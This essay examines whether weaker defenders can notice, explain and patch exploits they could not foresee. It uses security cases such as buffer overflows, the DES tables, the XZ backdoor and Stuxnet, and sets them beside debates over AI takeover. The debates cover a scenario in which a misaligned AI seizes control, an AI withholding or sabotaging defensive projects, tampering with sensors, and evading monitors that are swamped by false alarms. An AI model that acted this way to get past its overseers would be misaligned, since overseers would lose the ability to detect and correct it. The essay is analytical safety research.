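# Can weaker defenders recognize and patch exploits they could not have anticipated?

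## What adaptive defence assumes

Adaptive defence is the practice of changing a system's protections after seeing how someone got past them. Software makers do this routinely. After an attack succeeds, their engineers study it and ship a fix to every customer. People often apply the same reasoning to advanced AI. They accept that a very capable AI system might surprise its overseers once, but expect the overseers to learn from the surprise. This assumes that defenders who may be much less capable than the attacker can still notice what happened, work out how the attack succeeded and repair the fault before the attacker exploits it again. Computer security has long experience with all three tasks and the clearest terms for them.

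### From a crash to a corrected line

The first example in MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, is a program that asks for the user's last name. The program copies the answer into memory with room for 20 characters, without checking its length. If a user enters a 24-character name, the program writes past the end of that space and overwrites the neighbouring memory. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can sometimes make the computer run the attacker's own instructions.

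The missing check is a vulnerability, a fault in a system that lets someone make it do what its owners did not intend. Such faults can come from coding mistakes, design decisions, changes in a system's surroundings or unexpected interactions between systems, according to *Vulnerability*, a definition from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates their handling. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, in this case a particular overlong name. Until the program's maintainers learn of the fault, it is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no patch because they do not know one is needed.

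Suppose a user reports the crash. A programmer enters the same long name, sees the same failure and traces it to the line that reads the input. She rewrites the line so that it accepts no more than will fit. Her change is a patch, because it removes the vulnerability. The line she changed was the root cause, which is the underlying fault rather than the input that revealed it.

She could have left the line alone and made the fault harder to exploit. Many compilers, the tools that turn source code into a runnable program, can place a known value just after the storage space and halt the program if that value changes. Operating systems can shuffle the layout of memory so that an attacker cannot predict where to aim. These measures are mitigations, which block or limit an exploit without removing the fault behind it. MITRE warns that most cover only some overflows and rarely protect completely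 even against those. A program that halts itself has also stopped working, which may be all the attacker wanted. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "mitigate" for both patching and these measures in its 2022 guide to patch management. The narrower sense is better for judging defenders, because an attacker may still reach the same fault by another route if the defender has only blocked one.

Even this patch is easy to get slightly wrong. MITRE's example is in C, which marks the end of each piece of text with an extra character, so 20 places hold a name of only 19. A programmer who caps the name at 20 leaves a one-character overflow. The original 24-character name will probably no longer crash the program, so the patch will look complete.

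### The loop

The episode has five steps. They form a loop, because the last can send the defender back to the second.

1. Notice that an attack, or at least a failure, has happened. The crash made this easy.
2. Explain how it happened, down to the root cause. The programmer could reproduce the failure at will and read every line of the program.
3. Repair the fault. She had to change one line, and she had both the authority and the skill to change it.
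4. Deploy the repair wherever the fault exists, which means every installed copy of the program.
5. Check that the repair holds, using inputs other than the one that revealed the fault. A name of exactly 20 characters would have caught the faulty cap.

Professionals divide the work differently because they can usually assume that whoever finds a fault can explain it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* covers coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the process by which people who find faults and companies that can fix them work together before the public is told. Its phases are discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The "finder", typically a researcher, comes away from discovery knowing roughly what the fault is, so the explanation comes with the report and has no phase of its own. Some reporters, however, supply too little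 information for anyone to reproduce the problem, according to CERT/CC. CERT/CC also gives the reporter the job of confirming the fix, so the person checking it is someone who understood the fault from the start.

NIST advises organisations that install patches to know which vulnerabilities affect them, plan a response, carry it out, verify it and keep monitoring it. Verification means confirming that the patch is installed and has taken effect, so an organisation could follow every step correctly with a patch that missed the root cause.

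A static defender chooses its protections in advance and never changes them, while an adaptive defender changes them after seeing an attack. Suppose an attacker has a hundred exploits that rest on five root causes. If a static defender's protections stop none of them, all hundred keep working indefinitely. An adaptive defender that finds and removes each root cause before the next attack loses at most five times. One that only blocks each exploit as it appears can lose a hundred times, and one that cannot explain any of the attacks may do no better than the static defender. Most of the benefit of adapting therefore comes from removing root causes. The example assumes that the defender survives the first loss.

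Static protection can still be excellent. Java and some other languages manage memory automatically, which rules out this kind of overflow before anyone attacks. But the people who designed that protection had to know about overflows first, and the main danger from a superhuman attacker would be that it could exploit faults nobody had known to prevent.

### Weaker, and unable to anticipate

A weaker defender is a person, team or AI model that is less able than the attacker to find exploits in a particular domain. A defender can be weak in one domain and strong in another. A hospital's technicians may be far worse than a professional attacker at finding memory faults, yet know far better what their own machines should be doing at any given hour. An AI system could be superhuman at breaking software and ordinary at biology, or the reverse. A defender that is worse at finding exploits also may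 not be worse at the other steps of the loop, because recognizing an exploit after it has worked is a different task and may be much easier.

Defenders could not have anticipated an exploit if no review they would have run, no test they would have written and no list of known attack types would have led them to it. This is stricter than saying they did not anticipate it. The programmer with the name field did not anticipate the long name, but any competent reviewer would have tried one. MITRE treats a classic overflow as strong evidence that the programmer neglected even the most basic protections.

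The memory shuffling described above illustrates how this can happen. Attackers have defeated it with side channels, inferring a secret from a by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes. A reviewer looking for mistakes in code can understand every line and never think to time how long it takes to run. But once someone has demonstrated such an attack, other specialists can understand it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "strong uncontainability" covers a more extreme possibility, an agent whose strategies we would not expect to work even if we were shown them.

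### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made an argument about AI takeover that centred on defenders' capacity to respond. He was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had published that spring. In its darker ending, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains AI systems that it wrongly believes share its aims. An AI called Consensus-1 eventually takes control of the world and kills the human population with a biological weapon.

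Buterin accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument but objected to its ending. His main objection, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #125*, is that the leading AI acquires "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's capabilities, including defensive ones, stay roughly where they were, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, Buterin argued, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters against disease. He thought the endgame of cybersecurity strongly favoured defence. Against superhuman persuasion, he proposed that individuals have their own locally running AI, explicitly loyal to them.

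Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay with a point-by-point reply. He conceded that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, and that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could put the countermeasures in place quickly enough. But he doubted that such a rival would exist, because power would already have concentrated in one or two projects. If the trustworthy AIs were six months behind, he feared they would lose, perhaps because the stronger system would think of a strategy "that they didn't think of" or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would have been more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that.

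Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. In the scenario, every advanced defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AIs belong to one coalition. If an air filter or a wearable medical device would block a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski added that having more AI companies would not obviously help, since they would all train on similar data by similar methods.

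Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, disagreed with both replies. He thought a six-month lag seemed tolerable because attacker and defender alike would need years to build up physical infrastructure. He also thought sabotage carried risks for the saboteur. Developers could ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the human list included a great idea that the AI's list lacked, that would be a warning sign, and the developers could then train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list reforms OpenAI ought to adopt if it cared about concentrated power, yet its failure to adopt them has produced no consensus that it is acting in bad faith. OpenBrain's employees, he argued, would similarly struggle to tell a hostile AI from one with different priorities. When Lukas Finnveden pressed him, he accepted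 that a company united in distrusting its AI would be in a different position.

I find Davidson's test more useful against laziness than against a superior attacker.

It can catch an AI withholding ideas that human experts could come up with themselves, but those experts would not have come up with the exploits in question.

Mowshowitz sided mostly with Kokotajlo. He pointed out that the attacker can pick whichever method nobody is defending against, including one that everybody overlooked. He also traced much of the disagreement to Buterin's assumption that AIs only modestly less capable than the leader would remain loyal to the people they serve. Yudkowsky doubted that defenders respond at all. If defensive AI always keeps pace, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of psychosis induced by other AIs, and why did nobody build it beforehand? His example concerns will and attention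 more than ability, but being able to recognize and patch an exploit doesn't help a defender who never tries.

### The premise both sides share

Most of this exchange concerns who holds the defensive technology, how far behind they are and whether they can trust it. Buterin's filters and sensors defend against routes of attack that people can already name. Kokotajlo's unforeseen strategy wins because nobody prepared for it, and he does not discuss whether defenders could understand it afterwards, perhaps because few would be left to try in his scenario. Demski worries that the repairer is also the attacker. All three positions assume, largely without examining it, that once an exploit is discovered, it is understood and can be repaired.

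Two participants came close to questioning this assumption. Finnveden thought that at some level of AI capability, humans would probably be unable to judge which AIs were hostile or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. Davidson replied that the evidence might be clear enough, for instance if an AI tried to copy itself out of the company's control. He granted that a hostile AI might restrict itself to plots too complicated for another AI to explain to humans, but noted that this would leave it fewer plots to choose from. Thane Ruthenis went further than Finnveden. He argued that any checking tools a superintelligence supplied would exploit errors in proof-checking software or in human understanding. But Finnveden and Ruthenis were discussing how to judge an AI's offers and claims, and neither considered an attack that has already happened and left evidence.

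Buterin's position has since moved towards removing faults before anyone attacks. Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* reports that in May 2026 he argued for AI-assisted formal verification, in which a machine checks a mathematical proof that software behaves as intended. By September he was calling cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", provided the industry changes how it builds software. But CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* also records his caveat that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. For example, a proof could establish that the name field never overflows, and the field would still accept a name that belongs to somebody else. An exploit that nobody could have anticipated is likely to fall outside what anyone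 thought to define, so defenders would again have to recognize and patch it.

Other judgements from 2026 are similarly conditional. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), written after Anthropic announced a model with unusual skill at finding software faults, argues that defenders who use AI will have the advantage in the long run. In the short run, finding and exploiting faults seems easier than finding and fixing them, and many systems never receive patches. An earlier essay, Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), predicts that defence will win "eventually, probably", especially where systems are easy to patch and verify, which is where the third, fourth and fifth steps already work. The Block's *Ethereum Foundation doubles protocol security team, calls AI a 'more urgent risk'* (2026) reports that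 the foundation, which supports development of Buterin's platform, warned in November that AI models increasingly find vulnerabilities in production software faster than people can review them. Faults that AI has already found can therefore accumulate while they wait for human review.

The shared premise can fail at any step of the loop. The first step, noticing an attack by an unknown method, depends on whether the attack disturbs anything that defenders watch. The second, explaining the attack, depends on whether its traces are enough to reconstruct it. Strong uncontainability threatens this step in principle, since defenders cannot explain an attack that depends on facts they lack. The third step, repair, may be possible even when defenders can see a fault but not explain it. In the fourth, the fix must reach every exposed system before the attacker returns. The fifth is checking that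 the fix works, because exploits can return after a patch. Trusted weaker models and interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally, could help mainly with noticing, explaining and checking, provided that the attacker cannot deceive them as well.

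## Could an exploit stay unrecognizable after it has been seen?

Yudkowsky introduced strong uncontainability in 2015 with a thought experiment. If you asked someone from the 10th century how people in the 20th century might cool their houses, they might sensibly suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. They would never suggest an air conditioner. Even if they drew its exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to produce cold air. An air conditioner depends on the relation between pressure and temperature, and on electricity to drive a compressor, and nobody in the 10th century knew about either.

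Under his definition, the agent's plans depend on parts of the world that the observer cannot currently model, so the observer would need background facts as well as the plan to see why it should work. Ordinary unpredictability is a weaker property. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a wiki where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas about AI, illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play at least as well as it does. But a spectator who fails to predict a move still knows the rules and can usually see afterwards why the final position is lost.

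Both versions of the example concern what people can recognize in advance. In Arbital's version the observers see only a sketch, and nobody runs the machine or explains it. Defenders who have suffered an attack are better placed, because they have seen the machine run. Whether that is enough depends on the exploit:

- An obvious exploit is one that nobody thought of but that any competent defender understands on seeing it, like the overlong name that crashed the program.
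- A learnable exploit makes no sense at first, but becomes clear once investigation supplies the missing facts.
- An inexplicable exploit stays opaque to the defender however long they study it and whatever anyone tells them.

People in the 10th century could have learned how an air conditioner works. They had the same kind of brain as people today, and a patient teacher could have taught them about pressure, heat and electricity. Even without a teacher, someone with a running machine could feel cold air on one side and warm air on the other, and discover that it stops when the cable is cut.

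Yudkowsky leaves open whether a superintelligence will have inexplicable powers, which nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them, just as nobody can explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee that comes across one. He sets aside as trivial the case of a person with enough paper who follows written rules that simulate a mind that does understand. A chimpanzee could not do this, but it would be little help to a human defender, who might spend many lifetimes following the rules and have no idea what the answer meant.

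### What the general arguments support

Yudkowsky gives two main reasons to expect strong uncontainability. The first is that some domains are rich and only partly known. His main example is human psychology, where the exploits already discovered were often surprising. The second is that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th, although people in both were the same species, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

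The historical argument is good evidence that there are exploits people can learn to understand, but it is no evidence for inexplicable ones, because a person could learn everything that separated the two centuries. To extend the argument to the chimpanzee comparison, one would have to show that the gap between people and a superintelligence is more like a gap between species than one between centuries.

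Some domains, by contrast, are well understood. Chemists know enough to say that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Yudkowsky also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations. If physics allowed faster-than-light travel, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain, so their absence is weak evidence that physics doesn't allow it.

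These arguments limit what an attacker can achieve. They help much less in judging whether defenders would understand an attack within those limits, because people can know every rule of a system and still not understand what someone else has done with it.

### Fifteen years with the DES tables

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM developed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. It scrambles a 64-bit block of text in sixteen rounds under a 56-bit secret key. Each round combines pieces of the text with pieces of the key and passes the result through eight substitution tables. Each table turns six bits into four, so the whole set has only 512 entries. The government published every entry but not the reasons for choosing them, as Coppersmith (1994), who helped design the tables, later recounted in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

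Outsiders studied the tables closely, and by 1976 Martin Hellman, Whitfield Diffie and five colleagues had worked out several of their design rules. But no published work described the attack those rules were meant to stop, and many people suspected that the silence was meant to hide a deliberate weakness.

The attack was differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then follows the difference between them through the cipher. Before each table, DES combines the message with the key by XOR, an operation that gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two unequal ones. Both messages meet the same key bits, so the key cancels out of their difference:

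(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters the table without knowing the key. How well they can predict the output difference depends on the table. For any one input difference, the 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs. If those pairs were spread evenly over the 16 possible output differences, each difference would occur twice. In the first DES table, however, the input difference 110100 produces only eight of the 16, and one of them occurs in eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who guesses that one will be right a quarter of the time. With enough correct guesses in a row, the attacker can trace the difference through the whole cipher and recover bits of the key.

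IBM's designers knew all this by 1974. One of their rules allowed no output difference to occur in more than eight of 32 pairs, so each table a difference passes through cuts the attacker's chance to a quarter or less. Other rules forced differences to pass through many tables. The attacker's best remaining route used three neighbouring tables in every second round, and the designers arranged the tables to limit its probability to 35/8192, about 0.4 percent. They kept the rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that works against many other ciphers.

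Academics had to find the method for themselves. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without saying how it worked, and published accounts of the method began to appear in 1990. Biham and Shamir (1993) wrote a book on it, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. They estimated that attacking the full cipher would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages. The figure follows from the designers' work, because the route has to succeed six times over twelve rounds, and the chance of that is (35/8192)⁶, or about one in 160 trillion.

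Outsiders could have learned the purpose of the tables. They already had every entry and didn't need to discover a new law of nature. They didn't know what to look for, though anyone who does can check a table with pencil and paper by counting pairs. Some of the best cryptographers outside government went about fifteen years without knowing this.

DES is an imperfect stand-in for an exploit because its hidden feature was a strength. Outsiders had no visible damage to work backward from, so they had a harder start than they would have had after a successful attack. But they also had advantages that attack victims rarely have, including a small, fixed and completely public algorithm to study.

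Defenders who suspect a hidden weakness but lack the crucial fact may settle on a wrong explanation and act on it. Biham and Shamir found that small changes to DES would have made it far easier to break, so an outsider who tried to repair the suspicious tables could easily have weakened the cipher. Even the designers had not anticipated every attack. Shortly before Coppersmith wrote, Mitsuru Matsui developed a related attack, linear cryptanalysis. One design rule happened to help against it, but Coppersmith did not recall the designers using a stronger version that would have helped more.

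### The Firefox evidence

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In April 2026 it released a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Two versions before, it had fixed 22 found by an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an elite human researcher could have found any of the 271. It also rejects the prediction that future models will find new kinds of vulnerability that people can't understand. It argues that Firefox's defects are finite and understandable because the browser, though complex, was built in modules so that people could reason about whether each part is correct.

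Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, from May, rates 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, and describes a sample of the bugs that Mozilla's engineers fixed. One resembles the name field example. A table cell on a web page can be set to span all the remaining rows, which bypasses the usual limit on its height. Firefox stored the number of rows in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a number above 65,535, so a page with more rows overflowed it. Automated tests that feed the browser many unusual inputs had missed this for years. Another bug, fifteen years old, appears only when rare conditions in distant parts of the browser coincide. Few engineers would have understood it at a glance, but with a test case that reproduced it, they could follow how those conditions combined.

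Understanding earlier exploits also helped defenders against the stronger attacker. Security researchers had sent Mozilla several clever ways of escaping from the restricted process that displays web pages, all of which tampered with shared templates for objects in a more privileged part of the browser. Instead of fixing each escape separately, the engineers froze the templates by default. When they later read the logs of their AI bug-hunting system, they found that it had tried many similar escapes, which the frozen templates had stopped.

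All of this supports Mozilla's claim about Firefox as of spring 2026, but the claim is harder to extend to future models. Mozilla's engineers judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as the world's best human researchers, so we would expect it to find faults those researchers could find, but a superhuman model might find others.

Hindsight also affects the judgement. An engineer who asks whether a top researcher could have found a bug already has a working demonstration of it, and by then almost any bug looks findable. Counting pairs in the DES tables looks easy now for the same reason.

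People may also be able to understand a bug that none of them could have found. A reader made this point in the discussion under LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a short item on a Linux news site. Another reader had worried that AI models might find bugs no human could, leaving people to trust the tools about faults they could not understand. Mozilla's position is therefore stronger than its wording suggests, because future models could exceed every human researcher at finding faults and still find only ones that people can learn to understand.

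The larger gap in the evidence is that the AI was helping the defenders. Mozilla's engineers told it to build a test case for every bug, and found that better models also described more clearly what had gone wrong. A hostile AI would not provide this help. The process also filters what reaches the engineers. It dismisses speculation that it cannot reproduce, and the highest severity ratings rest on familiar crash symptoms. An unfamiliar kind of fault might therefore go unreported, although the filter does pass more than crashes, since one bug in the published sample depended on working out which inputs the browser should trust.

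Defenders also understood an exploit that criminals had built and never explained to them. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes an exploit for a widely used system administration tool. It let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check. A developer had written an assumption about whom to trust into the code, contradicting the tool's own login rules. Google's analysts could explain the flaw, and they worked with the tool's maker to disclose it before the planned mass attack. The criminals worked at roughly human level, probably with AI help, so the case extends Mozilla's finding to other software but doesn't test it against a superhuman attacker.

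The modularity argument has limits even for software. In a footnote, Mozilla concedes that as AI writes more code, programs may outgrow human comprehension, and their bugs may become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Its argument depends on developers continuing to insist on code that people can read. Code also runs on physical machines, and an exploit can use their physical behavior. In an Arbital thought experiment, an AI confined to a game of tic-tac-toe modulates its transistors to form a radio and contacts a bystander. The timing attacks that defeat memory shuffling are a modest real example of exploiting a machine's physical behavior.

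### Domains that nobody designed for readers

Many of the systems an advanced attacker might target have no human-readable design. In 2022, Yudkowsky extended his air conditioner example to the human mind in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that people understand their own brains poorly, and that those brains are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and afterimages from strong stimuli. He concluded that a much smarter opponent should be able to beat us there by methods we would not understand even if we watched them.

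People recognize most of the phenomena on his list, though. Anyone can measure the two lines in an optical illusion with a ruler, confirm that they are equal, and stop trusting their eyes about that drawing, without knowing what the visual system is doing. People could likewise recognize an exploit of the mind long before anyone could explain it. But persuasion has no obvious equivalent of the ruler. If an AI talks someone into a false belief, it has altered the judgement they would use to notice the attack, and colleagues who read the same conversation to check may come to believe it too.

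Biology has no design documents either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. The laws of chemistry limited what the drug could do, but knowing those laws wasn't enough to work out what it actually did. Researchers could probably learn how a novel biological attack works in the same way, since they can isolate an agent and experiment on it, but aspirin shows that this can take decades in evolved systems.

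Trained neural networks are like the DES tables, but far larger. A network's owner can see every number in it, but there may be billions of them, and training set their values without requiring that people be able to understand the result. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew what was going on inside these networks, and that their thoughts were probably built from concepts alien to ours. People can learn at least some of those concepts, since researchers have extracted chess ideas from a superhuman program and taught them to grandmasters. But Mozilla's argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because it depends on human engineers having divided the system into parts they can reason about.

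### Checking a plan and explaining an attack

*AGI Ruin* also makes the broader claim that people could not check a powerful AI's plans. Yudkowsky argues that such an AI searches options people never consider, and that its actions take effect in a world nobody fully understands. He adds that any plan drastic enough to remove the danger from other AI projects would rely on facts the AI had discovered and people had not. He concludes that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain.

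Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In research and development, he wrote, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also doubted that early powerful systems would be so alien. They might build scientific knowledge in a way that people would recognize, and they could transform the world by being fast and cheap well before they understood much that people do not. If he is right, defenders would for some time face a fast, cheap attacker whose exploits were mostly obvious or learnable.

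Readers who asked for examples were told that it is easier to recognize a good computer science paper than to write one, to test a computer chip than to build it, and to see that quantum mechanics fits the evidence than to invent it. Others objected that much of expertise lies in knowing what to ask, which a non-expert checker does not know. One pointed to Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before someone found the flaw. Several doubted that any of the examples of easy checking apply when a person or an AI is trying to deceive the checker, and experiments with weak judges have since begun to test this. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, later suggested in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that most of his differences with Christiano came down to how easy it is to verify solutions, though some readers disputed his account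 of Christiano's view.

The two sides are closer on the hardest cases than this exchange suggests. In a footnote, Christiano grants that an AI might tamper with sensors using facts or habits of thought entirely unfamiliar to humans, and that people might then fail to recognize the tampering even after studying the AI's proposed actions for a very long time. He also notes that some harmful actions have no consequences that people can understand for many years, by which time the world may have become too complex for them to judge.

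Most of the exchange is about approving a plan before anyone carries it out. Defenders who study an attack afterwards have evidence that someone checking a plan lacks, because some of the consequences have already happened, and this weakens Yudkowsky's argument as applied to them. But Christiano's principle helps them less than it first appears, because they have to come up with an explanation before they can verify it. With DES, the explanation could be checked by hand, but academics didn't come up with it until about 1990.

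Defenders who cannot explain an exploit also cannot tell whether it is inexplicable or just not yet explained. In 1985, for example, an outsider could not have known whether the secret of the DES tables would be discovered in five years or never. Defenders would therefore have to decide how long to keep investigating, and what to do in the meantime, without knowing whether they could ever find an explanation.

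## Noticing an attack whose method is unknown

Defenders have to suspect an attack before they can investigate it. One way to notice an attack is to recognize its method, as antivirus programs do when they compare files with a catalogue of known malicious code. This is quick and raises few false alarms, but the catalogue contains only methods that somebody has already studied. In 2007 someone submitted an odd piece of code to VirusTotal, a shared service for checking suspicious files. It was an early version of Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) recounts that no antivirus company understood the code at the time. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, thinks identifying it would have taken an extreme forensic effort by someone already looking for such an attack, and nobody then imagined one.

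The other way is to observe an effect that should not occur. For example, a file changes although nobody edited it, or a routine task takes longer than it did last week. The observer doesn't need to know the attacker's method, or even that such a method exists, but does need some expectation of how the system behaves. The most useful expectations are invariants, which are conditions that should always hold. A downloaded program should match the published copy bit for bit, so any difference is worth investigating. Other expectations describe only what is usual, and harmless events constantly violate them.

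An exploit that nobody could have anticipated won't be in any catalogue of known attacks. An attacker who breaks in by an unknown route may still do something familiar afterwards, such as copying a password file, and defenders can use a catalogue to recognize that. Otherwise, defenders have to detect the attack by its effects.

### Half a second too long

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools widely used on Linux. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to get past normal controls. It targeted sshd, the program that handles remote logins on most Linux servers. The program does not use XZ itself, but Debian and several other versions of Linux modify it to load a library that in turn loads XZ's library. The attacker hid most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. One line needed to activate the code appeared only in the packaged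 releases, not in the public repository where developers read the source.

Andres Freund, a software engineer, exposed the backdoor that March. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a rejected login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. High processor use first alerted him, not the slow login, as he explained to an LWN reader under his username, andresfreund (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*. He was running small performance tests and wanted the machine to be quiet, but sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time even though logins were failing immediately because of wrong usernames. A profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, traced the work to XZ's library but could not identify the function responsible. He then remembered an odd complaint from valgrind, a memory-checking tool, a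 few weeks earlier, after a software update. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences."

Freund described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. In this case, noticing the backdoor was far easier than explaining it. When he published his warning, he knew enough to tell people to upgrade, but he had not worked out exactly what the backdoor checked for or what it let an attacker do.

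The attacker had tried to suppress the clues. The second release included changes meant to stop the valgrind errors. The code also stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools, and when Freund first started sshd by hand, the delay disappeared. But on a normal start, the backdoor slowed sshd by searching tables of function names in memory. A more skilled programmer might have found a faster method. The episode is good evidence that an attentive person can notice an exploit they know nothing about, but weaker evidence that people would notice one from a superhuman attacker. We also don't know how many backdoors cause no delay and are still in use.

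Defenders could rely less on coincidence if they turned more of their expectations into invariants. Malka argues that build reproducibility could have caught the XZ backdoor mechanically. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. Building XZ from both the public repository and the packaged release would have produced two different programs, which would have raised an alarm even if nobody could guess what the extra code did. The check would miss an attack if all the malicious code were in the repository.

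### A thousand false alarms

Most odd events on a computer network are harmless, so defenders who detect attacks by their effects must investigate many false alarms. Suppose a company's monitoring system examines a million events a day, ten of them hostile, and flags 99 percent of the hostile events and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag about ten hostile events and 1,000 harmless ones each day.

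- Hostile events flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Harmless events flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

About 99 of every 100 alarms are false, although the system rarely misjudges an event. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the company would need about 21 people working eight-hour days to check them all. Staff would probably start to ignore the alarms.

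People who overlook how rare hostile events are will expect most alarms to be real, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to computer security and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits a detection system's performance. In the example, even if the system caught every hostile event, only 1 percent of its alarms would be real. For half its alarms to be real, it would have to flag no more than about one harmless event in 100,000, a hundred times fewer than it does now.

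A second, independent check helps much more. If the company ran every alarm through another test with the same error rates, about 9.8 real alarms and one false one would remain, so roughly 91 percent would be real. Freund had two such clues, the processor time and the valgrind errors, and together they were far more suspicious than either alone. But the calculation holds only if the two tests usually fail for different reasons, and a clumsy but innocent update could have caused both the slow logins and the memory errors.

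A more capable attacker makes a larger share of the alarms false. A mediocre attacker may need hundreds of attempts, each of which could trip an alarm. If a better one needs only one hostile event a day, about one in a thousand of the same monitoring system's alarms will be real. An attacker who knows which behavior the system flags can also avoid that behavior.

### Stuxnet and the ordinary breakdown

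Attackers can also make the damage look like routine failures. The centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, were an obsolete design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Iran accepted constant breakages because it could build the machines faster than they failed. A protection system closed the valves around any failing centrifuge so that the rest could keep running. On the control room screens, a shut-off centrifuge appeared as a grey dot among green ones. A press photograph from 2008 shows two grey dots, which apparently didn't concern anyone.

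Stuxnet's first attack took over this protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the operators and the automatic alarms. Meanwhile it closed valves, which raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It also appears to have altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that separate controllers would treat any pressure as normal and leave the relief valves shut. The malicious code monitored the machines closely, and Langner infers that the attackers meant to wear out the rotors early without breaking many at once. If hundreds of centrifuges had failed together, Iranian engineers could have found the cause fairly easily.

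In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method. About once a month, new code either sped the rotors up from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, or slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, passing through speeds at which they vibrate and can crack. Langner found that only the pressure attack used the replayed readings, though many accounts attribute them to the speed attack. CBS News, for example, reported that the malware spun the centrifuges too fast while feeding false signals to the plant's computers. The speed attack instead suspended the program that would have updated the displayed speed. Any screen showing the speed would have kept the last normal value, which looked right because the rotors normally run at a constant speed.

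The attackers had not disguised the sound of the centrifuges, so staff in the hall could probably have heard 164 or more of them slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The attackers also could not hide the broken machines. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) judged this to be more than expected, even for a model that often broke. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency noticed the unprecedented failure rate in January 2010, but according to Kim Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day*, the cause was apparently a mystery to both them and the Iranian technicians. Langner cautions that the breakdowns in those reports could have had an entirely different cause. Because machines at the plant routinely failed,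 it was and still is hard to tell whether the attack caused these breakdowns.

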